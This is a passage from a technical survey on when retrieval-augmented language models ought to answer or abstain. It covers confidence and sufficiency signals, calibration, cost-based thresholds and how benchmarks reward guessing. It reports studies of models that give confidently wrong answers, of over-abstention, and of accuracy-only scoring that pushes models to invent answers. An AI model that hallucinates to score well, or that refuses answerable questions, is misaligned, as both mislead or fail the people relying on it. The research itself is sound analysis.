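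A sufficiency rating sets a higher standard, because the passages have to settle the question. Joren and colleagues prompt their rater to list the smaller questions it would need to answer, including any about assumptions in the original question, then answer them and give a final label of 1 or 0. The rater isn't given the system's answer, so it can't detect when the system has misread a sufficient passage.

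An entailment check can detect this because it compares the passage with the finished answer. MiniCheck, a model trained for this, scores from 0 to 1 how well a document supports a sentence. If the pharmacy's page lists 4 p.m. and the system answers 6 p.m., the score should be low. If the page is out of date and the system copies it correctly, the score should still be high.

### Signals from the model

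A developer can ask the model how confident it is. This adds little expense and works with commercial models whose internal probabilities aren't disclosed. But even strong models can be as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading agents, including GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5, on questions about an invented collection of financial documents. When the relevant documents were mixed in with many others, the agents got roughly 20% to 33% of the answers wrong, depending on the model. Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. If so, withholding answers below a confidence cut-off would block correct answers as readily as wrong ones. Sánchez also found that some conclusions depended on the automatic grader, which may have marked a few correct answers as wrong.

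Another approach, called P(True), is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "True", divided by the total for "True" and "False". If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. Because the same model writes and judges the answer, a misconception that produced the answer may also lead the model to rate it as true.

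A developer can also sample several answers to the same question, as Zhou and colleagues did, and use the share that agree as the score. The developer should group the answers by meaning, so that "6 p.m." and "18:00" count as the same answer. A related measure, semantic entropy, measures how spread out the answers are across these groups. For ten answers, its simplest form is 0 if they all agree, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 0.69 if they split five to five. Sampling reveals guesses, since a model that invents a date will often invent a different one next time, but it doesn't reveal errors that the model makes every time. Ten runs also cost about ten times as much as one.

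### How documents distort confidence

A system that retrieves documents needs these signals to work when the prompt contains passages, but they are often less reliable then. Zhou and colleagues found, for example, that irrelevant documents worsened calibration. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, each answering from three retrieved Wikipedia passages. They sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. This measure, called the expected calibration error, averaged more than 40 percentage points for every model.

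They then gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two other passages. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, calibration became much worse, but stated confidence stayed about the same. When the extra passages were irrelevant, confidence rose. P(True) also did poorly. Its average AUROC with Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, was 0.43, slightly worse than random scores.

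Searching can also raise a model's confidence in its mistakes. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, looked at questions that a small model got wrong both with and without a search tool. On one set, its average confidence in those wrong answers was 88% without search and 95% after training to use search. On mathematics problems, a tool for running code lowered confidence in wrong answers, from 97% to 87% on one set. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since faulty code often produces an error message but a search for the wrong thing still returns pages.

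Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) argue in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* that the problem affects the standard methods in general. They tested seven uncertainty measures, all based on ten sampled answers per question, with two older models of about seven billion parameters. One measure is roughly the number of different meanings among the ten answers. Its averages on the PopQA question set were as follows.

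| Document in the prompt | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 4.18 |
| Irrelevant | 2.28 | 1.08 |
| Relevant | 1.17 | 1.08 |

An irrelevant document made Mistral's answers agree with each other as closely as a relevant one did. In some replies, Mistral may have repeated only that the document didn't help, which would be harmless. But a developer relying on this measure would still take the agreement as a sign of a good answer.

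To identify what goes wrong, Soudani and colleagues compare the model's answers with and without the document, and specify how uncertainty should change in five cases.

| Effect of the document on the answer | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|
| The answer stays the same, and the document supports it | Fall |
| The answer stays the same, and the document contradicts it | Rise |
| The answer changes from one that the document contradicts to one that it supports | Fall |
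| The answer changes from one that the document supports to one that it contradicts | Rise |
| The answer stays the same, and the document is unrelated | Stay about the same |

The seven measures generally fell when they should, but they also tended to fall when they should have risen. None fully met the last condition across the question sets. A measure that dropped whenever a document was provided would produce similar results, so the two successes are weak evidence that the measures work.

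Their remedy is to multiply the old uncertainty by a correction factor:

1.20 − (0.05*E* + 0.05*S*₁ + 0.90*S*₂).

Here *E* is how closely the two answers agree, *S*₁ is how well the document supports the answer given without it, and *S*₂ is how well it supports the answer given with it. All three run from 0 to 1, and MiniCheck can supply the two support scores. If the answer stays the same, the factor is 0.20 when the document fully supports it and 1.15 when the document doesn't support it at all.

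With Llama 2, this correction raised the AUROC of the measure in the table from 0.62 to 0.72 on PopQA, and by 0.08 to 0.10 on two other datasets. Since *S*₂ has nearly all the weight, most of the gain probably comes from adding an entailment check to a signal that lacked one. The formula improves the ranking of answers but doesn't produce a probability, although Soudani and colleagues call it a calibration function. A developer would still need to recalibrate the result before comparing it with *t*.

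### Combining confidence with sufficiency

Joren and colleagues combine a signal from the model with one from the passages. Their method has four steps:

1. **Get the model's confidence.** For an open model, they sample 20 answers to each question and ask the model five times whether an answer is correct, which gives a version of P(True). That would be expensive with commercial models, so they ask those for their two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and keep the higher one.
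2. **Rate the context.** A smaller model, FLAMe, reads the retrieved text in chunks of 1,600 tokens (roughly 1,200 words). If it labels any chunk sufficient, the whole context counts as sufficient.
3. **Combine the two.** A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, learns how much weight each signal deserves in predicting errors.
4. **Apply a threshold.** The system withholds the answer if the combined score is too low.

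A logistic regression adds up weighted signals and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With *c* for confidence and *s* for sufficiency (1 or 0), the estimated chance of being correct is

1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*s*)).

Suppose the fitted weights are *w*₀ = −4, *w*₁ = 6 and *w*₂ = 1, and the error penalty *L* is 3, which makes the threshold 75%.

| Confidence | Context | Estimated chance of being correct | Decision |
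|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Sufficient | 86% | Answer |
| 80% | Insufficient | 69% | Decline |
| 95% | Insufficient | 85% | Answer |
| 50% | Sufficient | 50% | Decline |

The system can therefore give an answer that the model is very sure of even when the context doesn't support it, as it should with "William Shakespeare". It can also decline to give a doubtful answer when the context is sufficient. A rule based only on whether the context is sufficient would withhold the first answer and give the second.

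The combined score usually did better than confidence alone. For Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, it raised selective accuracy by more than 10% when the system answered only the questions with the highest scores. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same set, the gain was more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions.

For Gemma 27B on Musique, the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero, so the combined score was the same as confidence alone. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy on Musique, 18.4%. They suggest that when a model gets most questions wrong, its confidence alone predicts most of the errors. Their other results fit this explanation. On Musique, Gemma was right on 23% of questions with sufficient context and 10% without, so the label separated one group of mostly wrong answers from another. On HotpotQA, the figures were 64% and 38%.

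The label may also have been less accurate on Musique, because a rater that reads one chunk at a time can miss an answer that combines facts from different chunks. Either way, a signal that helps with one model and one kind of question may not help with another, so developers have to train the regression on questions like those the system will receive.

### Changing the names in the evidence

A model can be confident, and the context can look sufficient, even when the answer came from the model's memory. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes to match. A program replaces the names of people, organizations and places in the question and passages with invented ones, such as "Elian Voss" for a person, and shifts the dates by up to ten years. Each name gets the same replacement throughout, so the relationships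 in the text don't change.

The model answers the original question and three altered versions. The program changes the names in the altered answers back to the originals, and another model checks whether each answer matches the original one. If Ms Smith runs a company in the original passage and is called Elian Voss in the altered version, the model should answer "Elian Voss", which the program changes back to "Ms Smith". If the model still answers "Ms Smith", or can no longer answer, the original answer probably didn't come from the passage. The system answers only if at least two of the three altered answers match the original.

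In one case, the question is what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, and the passage mentions only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" in all five sampled replies, and the sufficiency score was just high enough to favor answering. With Bale's name replaced, the model answered "winger" once and twice replied that it found no information, so Twin Worlds abstained.

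Nguyen and colleagues compared the method with several others. These are some of their results for GPT-5.1.

| Method | Answerable questions declined (MIRAGE) | All answerable questions answered correctly (MIRAGE) | Unanswerable questions declined (FaithEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.6% | 91.3% | 5.1% |
| Agreement among samples | 1.8% | 92.5% | 16.4% |
| Sufficiency rating | 49.6% | 44.7% | 70.7% |
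| Twin Worlds | 0.5% | 93.0% | 70.1% |

Twin Worlds declined about as many unanswerable questions as the sufficiency rating did, and it declined almost no answerable ones. It barely changed accuracy on the answerable questions, which GPT-5.1 already handled well.

The researchers also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which the model's samples agreed and the sufficiency score favored answering. Twin Worlds declined 71% of them, compared with 9% for sample agreement and 11% for the sufficiency score. Those two methods were bound to do badly because the researchers chose questions that both got wrong. A fairer comparison is with the best method not used to select the questions, which declined 31%.

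Invented names work better than other real names. When the passages did not support an answer, GPT-5.1's answers still matched the original 22% of the time with invented names and 48% of the time with other real names, probably because real names bring back some of what the model learned about them. The method needs four runs of the model instead of one, and took 3.8 seconds per question in one test, compared with 1.6 for a plain prompt. The program missed names in about 4% of cases, and the method is unsuitable for questions that don't involve names, such as mathematics problems.

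Twin Worlds would probably reject the answer "William Shakespeare" when the source is the biography that mentions only *Hamlet*, because the altered biography would be about Elian Voss. A developer who requires strict grounding would want this rejection, but it is over-abstention if the aim is to give as many correct answers as possible.

### Noticing a false source

A system can copy its answer from a passage that is clear and relevant but wrong, like the pharmacy page with last year's hours.

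| Signal | What it compares | Likely result with a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Question and passage | High, because the subject is right |
| Sufficiency rating | Question and passage | Sufficient, because the passage gives a definite answer |
| Entailment check | Passage and answer | Supported |
| Agreement among samples | The model's answers with one another | High, if every sample copies the passage |
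| Stated confidence and P(True) | The answer with whatever the model has read or learned | High, unless the model's memory disagrees and affects the score |
| Twin Worlds | Answers before and after the names change | High, because the answer follows the passage |

Most of these signals measure agreement with the text, so they would not detect an error copied from a false document. Some make the problem worse. Soudani and colleagues state that they assume the document is trustworthy and correct. If a false document turns a right answer into a wrong one, their formula multiplies the uncertainty by 0.30, so the system becomes more confident even though its answer is now wrong.

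Twin Worlds has the same limitation by design. In GRAB-RAG, Setiawan made a misleading passage by replacing the singer Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's, the same kind of change that Twin Worlds makes. A model that follows every change of name, as Twin Worlds requires, will answer "Anne Archer". Nguyen and colleagues tested Twin Worlds on questions that the evidence did not answer, but not on passages that gave false answers.

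A system can notice that a source is false only by checking it against the model's memory or a second source. *NOVA* uses the model's memory. Liu and colleagues train models to fall back on what they learned in training when any of the passages is false, because the model can't reliably tell which passage is true. How well this works depends on the model's memory. For example, GRAB-RAG's conflict checks withheld many correct answers by models that knew little about the questions.

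Whether it is worth checking passages against the system's memory depends on how accurate that memory is. As a rough example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 supporting passages are false, and that the system declines whenever its memory conflicts with the passage. If memory conflicts with all the false passages and 40% of the true ones, the system avoids 50 wrong answers but loses 380 correct ones, so the check is worthwhile only if the error penalty is above 7.6. If memory conflicts with all the false passages but only 5% of the true ones, the system loses about 48 correct answers, and the check is worthwhile at any penalty above about 1.

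Those figures are right only if the model's memory never contains the same error as the passage. But models learn largely from the kinds of pages that they later retrieve, so a popular myth may be in both. If memory contains the same error for half of the false passages, the check avoids only 25 wrong answers, and the penalties at which it becomes worthwhile double to about 15 and 2. The check works even less well for outdated facts, because the memory of a model trained before PayPal changed its chief executive would agree with the old article.

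A recent news report would have exposed that error, so a second source can reveal errors that a system can't detect from memory. But the second source has to be independent of the first. A system can look for signs of copying, such as identical wording or a shared citation, but it often can't trace where a page got its information.

A developer could add these outside signals, along with the page's date and the type of site, to a regression like the one Joren and colleagues used. The training questions would need to include false sources about as often as the system encounters them in use. If every source in the training set is correct, the regression can't learn that an old page deserves less trust, and it will overestimate the chance that a supported answer is right.

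## Setting the threshold: wrong answers against unanswered questions

Even with recalibrated estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct, a developer has to choose the minimum probability at which the system answers. Raising this threshold reduces the number of wrong answers, but the system also withholds more answers that would have been right.

### The curve of error against coverage

Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,000 questions with known answers and sorts the system's answers into four bands by their estimated chance of being correct.

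| Band | Questions | Correct | Coverage if the system answers this band and those above | Selective accuracy | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 96% | 50% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| B | 240 | 85% | 74% | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| C | 160 | 60% | 90% | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| D | 100 | 25% | 100% | 80.5% | 19.5% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, and each threshold is a point on it. If the scores ranked the answers at random, the curve would be flat at 19.5%. Better ranking lowers the curve everywhere except at 100% coverage, where the system answers every question regardless of ranking.

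Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, measured such curves for two small open models on multiple-choice medical exams. On 2,816 English questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 43.9% wrong when it answered all of them and 9.8% wrong when it answered only the fifth it was most confident about. At *L* = 9, even those answers would earn an average of only about 0.02 points each. The other model, Jais, had confidence scores that separated right from wrong answers much less well in Arabic (an AUROC of 0.58, against 0.73 for Qwen in English), so declining would help it less.

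*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) reports a much better curve on questions from the same English collection. With errors capped at 15%, two small models, one of them also Qwen2.5-7B, kept 58.7% of their answers on average and got 13.8% of those wrong. If their overall error rate was near 43.9%, about 87% of the withheld answers must have been wrong, a higher error rate than picking one of four options at random would give. The two tests probably differed in their questions or set-up, so a developer should measure the curve on questions from the service itself.

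Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Franc and colleagues point out that this area is the expected error rate if someone picks the coverage at random. But a developer uses only one point on the curve, and the system with the smaller area may have the higher error rate at that point.

### Choosing a point from costs or from a cap

If the developer can state the error penalty *L*, the threshold *t* follows from it. These are the total scores for the 1,000 questions.

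| Bands answered | *L* = 1 (*t* = 50%) | *L* = 4 (*t* = 80%) | *L* = 9 (*t* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 460 | 400 | **300** |
| A and B | 628 | **460** | 180 |
| A, B and C | **660** | 300 | −300 |
| All | 610 | 25 | −950 |

The system should answer questions in three bands at *L* = 1, in two at *L* = 4, and in only the first at *L* = 9. The loss from assuming the wrong *L* is the best score in a column minus the score the system gets.

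| Developer assumes | Points lost if *L* is really 1 | Points lost if *L* is really 4 | Points lost if *L* is really 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 1 | 0 | 160 | 600 |
| *L* = 4 | 32 | 0 | 120 |
| *L* = 9 | 200 | 60 | 0 |

Here, assuming too low a penalty lowers the score more than assuming too high a one. A developer who is unsure should use the average of the plausible values, because each policy's score falls linearly as *L* rises. If *L* is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the average is 5 and the threshold is 83%, so the system should answer bands A and B. That policy averages 404 points, compared with 380 for A alone and 180 for the first three bands.

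Some organizations can't name a penalty for wrong answers but can judge whether a given number of extra correct answers justifies the extra errors. Adding band B brings 204 more correct answers and 36 more wrong ones, or 5.7 correct answers per error. Adding band C brings 96 correct and 64 wrong, or 1.5 per error. If a manager would accept band B but reject band C, their choice implies that *L* is between 1.5 and 5.7, and the system should answer questions in bands A and B.

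The other approach is to cap the error rate. With a cap of 10%, the system can answer A, B and 60 of the 160 questions in C, chosen at random. A cap is easy to write into a contract, but it makes the number of hard questions the system can answer depend on how many easy ones it receives. Suppose the number of easy questions, in band A, doubles to 1,000. The system can now answer all of band C and still meet the cap, with 140 errors in 1,400 answers, even though each answer in band C still has a 40% chance of being wrong. With a stated penalty, the extra easy questions would not have changed the decision on band C.

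### Who pays for a wrong answer

To find *L*, a developer can ask how many correct answers the people affected would give up to avoid one wrong answer. In a pub quiz where a blank and a wrong answer both score nothing, *L* is zero, so any guess is worth writing down. Now suppose a nurse asks the system for a drug dose. If a correct answer saves the nurse ten minutes with a reference book, and the hospital would spend 1,000 minutes of staff time to prevent one wrong dose, then *L* is 100 and the threshold is 99%, so the system should decline even the questions in band A.

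Wrong answers and unanswered questions harm different people. The nurse loses ten minutes when the system declines, the patient suffers if the dose is wrong, and the developer loses customers if the system declines too often. A developer who sets the threshold by customers' reactions ignores the harm to the patient.

Customers' reactions are also a poor guide to errors. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of correct answers, invented ones and, for most groups, refusals to answer. People rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale, giving correct answers about 0.75 points more than wrong ones, and answers of either kind about 1.9 points more than refusals. If we treat satisfaction as the score and set a refusal at zero, a wrong answer earns about two-thirds as much as a correct one. The error penalty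 is then roughly −0.7, so a system scored this way should never decline.

Participants did rate the wrong answers as less accurate, by about 0.8 points, so they preferred an answer they doubted to no answer. But the questions were general knowledge, and participants had nothing at stake in the answers. Nahar and colleagues say that dissatisfaction alone doesn't justify relaxing a refusal policy, and that clinical or legal services may need to decline more often.

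A wrong answer can also lead someone who would have stayed undecided to act on the error. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. This is a reason to set *L* higher than a simple comparison between a wrong answer and no answer would suggest.

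### What users do after an abstention

The penalty scale gives an abstention 0 points regardless of what the user does next, which may be to rephrase the question, ask a colleague or try another tool. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) observed this in a trial of a World Bank assistant with more than 2,200 participants. The assistant answers from the bank's own reports and otherwise replies "I don't know" with a reason. It declined 40–70% of questions when the collection held about 50 reports and less than 10% after the collection grew to more than 4,000, a larger change than most developers could make by adjusting a threshold.

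In 20 interviews, most people welcomed the abstentions. One treated them as a sign of a gap in the research, and another rephrased the question until they got an answer. Others saw them as a failing, and one warned that they would switch to Google if the assistant kept refusing. Several wanted the assistant to suggest a narrower question or name another source. People who agree to an interview may be more patient than the average user. About three-quarters of all users never came back for a second session, but the logs don't show whether abstentions were the reason.

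The threshold depends on what the user does after the system declines, just as it depends on whether declining an unanswerable question earns a point. If the user's next step is worth *f* points on average, the threshold becomes (*L* + *f*)/(1 + *L*). If *L* = 4 and the user will turn to another chatbot that is right 70% of the time and believe whatever it replies, *f* is −0.5 and the threshold falls from 80% to 70%. If the user will instead call a pharmacist who is right 99% of the time, and the delay takes away 0.1 points, *f* is 0.85 and the threshold rises to 97%. A system that can hand over to a reliable person should therefore decline more often than one whose users will turn to an unreliable source.

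Abstentions can also change how often people accept later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions. On the last two decisions, where everyone received advice, those who rated themselves as experts accepted it 53.3% of the time if they had seen abstentions and 38.2% if they had not. The other participants accepted it 68.1% of the time if they had seen abstentions and 73.4% if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

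The advice was always sound and the system abstained at random, so the experts weren't responding to better advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to a lighter mental burden, since the experts had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own view. The effect is useful when experts ignore good advice. But the system had told this group that it would give advice only when that was likely to help, and the same message could lead people to trust a system that declines at random and answers badly. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, though, occasional refusals did not lead people to rate a system's answers as more accurate.

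Giving a reason for a refusal can make it more satisfying, but the benefit was smaller when refusals were more frequent. When 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, a short reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When 4 of the 18 were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

### One threshold for every question

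Most services receive questions with very different stakes. Suppose the 1,000 questions go to a hospital assistant. 200 are about drug doses, with a penalty of *L* = 9, and 800 are about visiting hours and parking, with *L* = 1. Both kinds have the same mix of bands. The best single threshold is based on the average penalty, 2.6, so the system answers bands A and B for both kinds and scores 538. With a separate threshold for each kind, it answers only band A for doses and the first three bands for everything else, and scores 588.

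Separate thresholds require the system to distinguish high-stakes questions from low-stakes ones. A question about whether a visitor may bring grapefruit can be high-stakes even though it sounds harmless, because grapefruit interacts with several drugs. Treating low-stakes questions as high-stakes loses only 200 points per 1,000 questions, while the reverse loses 600, so it is sensible to give doubtful cases the stricter threshold. The stakes also depend on who is asking. A pharmacist who will check the dose anyway loses less from an error than a parent at home, and no single threshold will suit both if the system can't tell them apart.

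### Guarantees on the error rate

A small test can wrongly suggest that a system will keep to its error cap on new questions. Answering A, B and C has a true error rate of 13.3%, which is above a 10% cap. But in a test with 100 questions in the same proportions, the measured rate would be 10% or less about one time in five by chance. With 1,000 questions, that would happen less than one time in a thousand.

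*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) handles this by comparing the cap with an upper confidence bound instead of the measured error rate. In the four-band test, A and B together had 56 errors in 740 answers (7.6%), with a 95% upper bound of about 9.4%, so they would pass a cap of 10% but not 8%.

When many thresholds are compared, the loosest one that passes may have passed by luck. The measured error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls, because a run of correct answers brings it down again, and the chosen threshold may be the one where such a run happened to end. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact case in which a published method exceeds its error cap for this reason, even though the test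 questions and the new ones come from the same source. Lin and Dong require every stricter threshold to pass as well, which removes isolated lucky thresholds, but their guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large test.

Wang and colleagues get a guarantee for a test of limited size by starting from a threshold already known to be safe and loosening it only slightly. Suppose the cap is 10% and the safe threshold admits A and B. Per 1,000 questions, the system then gives 740 answers. The cap allows 74 errors and the system makes 56, which leaves a margin of 18. In the worst case, every extra answer is wrong, and each one reduces the margin by 0.9 because it adds one error but raises the number allowed by 0.1. The margin would therefore permit 20 more answers, which the method reduces to 17 to allow for the chance that the safe threshold looks unsafe in the new test. The true error rates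 would have permitted 60, so the developer gives up 43 answers per 1,000 questions for the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the average over many possible tests, so a developer who runs one test may still end up with a threshold that breaks the cap.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of conformal prediction, a related family of methods, for long answers. A program splits each answer into single claims, scores every claim and deletes those that don't score above a threshold. Suppose a developer has 99 test answers and wants at least a 90% chance that all the remaining claims in a new answer are true. For each test answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would delete every false claim, then uses the 90th lowest of the 99 results. The new answer's own lowest such threshold is unknown, but it is equally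 likely to fall in any of 100 places among the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold in use.

This argument works however poor the scores are, since bad scores only make the filter delete more. It does require exchangeability, which roughly means that the new question could just as well have been one of the test questions. Mariya checked a similar guarantee, for sets of answer options, by splitting each exam at random so that this condition held. In all 24 settings, the share of sets containing the right option was within 0.6 percentage points of the guaranteed rate.

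The guarantee also covers only the average over all questions. If six questions in seven are about anatomy and the rest are about pharmacology, a system can meet a 90% guarantee with 95% on anatomy and 60% on pharmacology. The guarantee depends, too, on how someone labelled the test answers. If the labeller marked claims as true because the source contained them, the guarantee covers whether sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true.

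### When conditions change

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when exchangeability fails, using biographies, mathematics problems and ordinary search questions. They gave every system a reference text with enough information to work out the true answer, so the tests don't cover failed searches or false sources.

In one test, researchers set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims written by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of answers with no false claims could then fall below the target, and on mathematics it fell well below. Some entailment checks still met the target, but they deleted many true claims to do so, and their behavior changed when the researchers switched models. A developer who updates the language model but keeps the old threshold would face a similar problem.

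In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of fully true answers dropped sharply. Putting the same proportion of false claims into the test used to set the threshold brought the share back to its target, but made the threshold so strict that many more answers were empty. The developer would also have to know that proportion beforehand, and underestimating it left the share well below the target.

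Empty answers are a problem even under stable conditions. An answer with no claims counts as free of false claims under the usual measure, so a system can meet a strict target by deleting every claim. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers keep at least one claim and how many keep enough claims to settle the question.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets its thresholds on questions set aside for that purpose, but claims no guarantee if the questions change. This is more realistic for most services, because their users, documents and models all change. A developer can still sample recent answers, check them by hand and reset the threshold when the error rate drifts.

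### Partial answers, questions and stated confidence

When a system isn't sure enough to answer in full, a less specific answer may be better than "I don't know". Suppose a system has a 60% chance of correctly naming the year a library opened and a 92% chance of correctly naming the decade, and a correct decade is worth 0.6 points to the user. At *L* = 4, giving the year scores −1 on average, declining scores 0, and giving the decade scores 0.92 × 0.6 − 0.08 × 4 = 0.23.

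For a multiple-choice question, the system can offer a list of likely options, which helps only if the list is short. On the English exam in Mariya's test, Qwen's lists had to average 2.5 of the four options to include the right one 90% of the time, and a quarter of them contained all four. For Jais in Arabic, two-thirds of the lists contained every option, so they didn't narrow the choice.

The assistant can also ask a clarifying question. In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) imagines someone who asks a legal assistant whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The assistant finds the correct rule and replies that employees qualify after two years' service, but this user has worked for fourteen months. The answer follows a correct source but leaves the user misinformed. The assistant should have asked how long they had worked there. Baidya's rule is to ask when the user could supply the missing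 information and to abstain when nobody in the conversation could.

Systems often fail to recognize when they should abstain. Baidya trained a small model to choose between answering, asking and abstaining, and it recognized 58% of the cases that called for abstention, compared with 13% for the best system without that training. Better retrieval alone raised the rate of invented answers from 42.7% to 51.7%.

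The system can also answer and state its confidence. If it gives a closing time with 85% confidence, a user who would lose little from a wasted trip can go, and one with a long drive can call first. Each user applies their own threshold, so the system doesn't need to know what a wrong answer would cost them. But the confidence figure must be accurate, because a user who relies on one that is far too high would be worse off than one who saw none. Before any correction, Qwen was more than 99% confident in 69% of its answers to the English exam, and only 66% of those were right.

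### When another search makes abstention worse

Searching again can't help if the question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or were ambiguous, such as what the capital of Georgia is.

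Search raised accuracy on answerable questions by about 13 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8% (a relative increase of 24.0%). It lowered correct abstention by about 6 or 7 points, to 47.7% (a relative decrease of 12.8%). Much of that decrease comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct abstention dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost 2.5 points on average, so for most models the harm from having a search tool was small.

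Repeated searching is harder to justify. Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make from 0 to 19. The model's accuracy on answerable questions rose most with the first search and levelled off after about seven, but its rate of correct abstention kept falling throughout, and the computation it used per correct response kept rising.

The results differ from those of Thakur and colleagues, whose models became much better at abstaining when given *Minecraft* pages, probably because the questions were of a different kind. A page that covers a game's armor but omits copper horse armor suggests that the answer is missing. For a question that falsely assumes tigers lay eggs, a search returns many pages about tigers and eggs but few that correct the mistake. The models abstained correctly on only 16–20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant documents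 seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when all of them indicated that the question had no answer. Only 13–22% of the documents the searches returned indicated that there was no answer.

Xie and colleagues then tried several remedies with six of the models.

| Remedy | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Tell the model that it may decline | 69.9% | 60.2% |
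| Show it examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Have it judge first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Add documents stating that the question has no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% |

The added documents had little effect, perhaps because they ranked too low in the search results. Changing the prompt helped more, which counts against Baidya's view that only training can teach a model when to decline.

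Whether showing examples is worthwhile depends on the error penalty, *L*, and on the share of questions that have no answer. Showing examples loses 1.8 correct answers per 100 answerable questions and prevents about 13 wrong ones per 100 unanswerable questions. If the lost answers become abstentions, showing examples is worthwhile when *L* is above about 0.14 if half of the questions are unanswerable, but only when *L* is above about 2.6 if one in twenty is.

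## How scoring and training reward guessing or declining

A prompt or filter can make a system decline more often, but the underlying model already tends to guess or to decline. That tendency comes from training and from the tests developers use to compare versions of a model. Most of these tests count only correct answers.

### Accuracy as the only score

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, the error penalty *L* and the correctness threshold are both 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that declining is then never the best reply, because a model always assigns at least one possible answer some chance of being correct.

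"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten tests from influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench's graders mark replies out of ten, and their instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An invented answer may therefore still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

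Accuracy can mislead, as a test of two OpenAI models shows. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, 4,326 short factual questions, first as written and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions at *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |
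| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59 |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −55 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5 mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5 mini was more accurate. Its extra guesses added about 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so declining was the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about a tenth of the credit for a correct one.

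### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a question might include the rule that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75. This is equivalent to giving 1 point for a correct answer, deducting 3 for a wrong one and giving 0 for abstaining, so the model should answer only if its chance of being correct is above 75%. The method works with any existing test. If there is no penalty, the added text is just an instruction to give a best guess.

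In a trial on the same 4,326 questions, they combined this with a simple check against hallucination. The model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Accuracy with the check | Score at *L* = 1, plain question | Score at *L* = 1, rule stated | Score with rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
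| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
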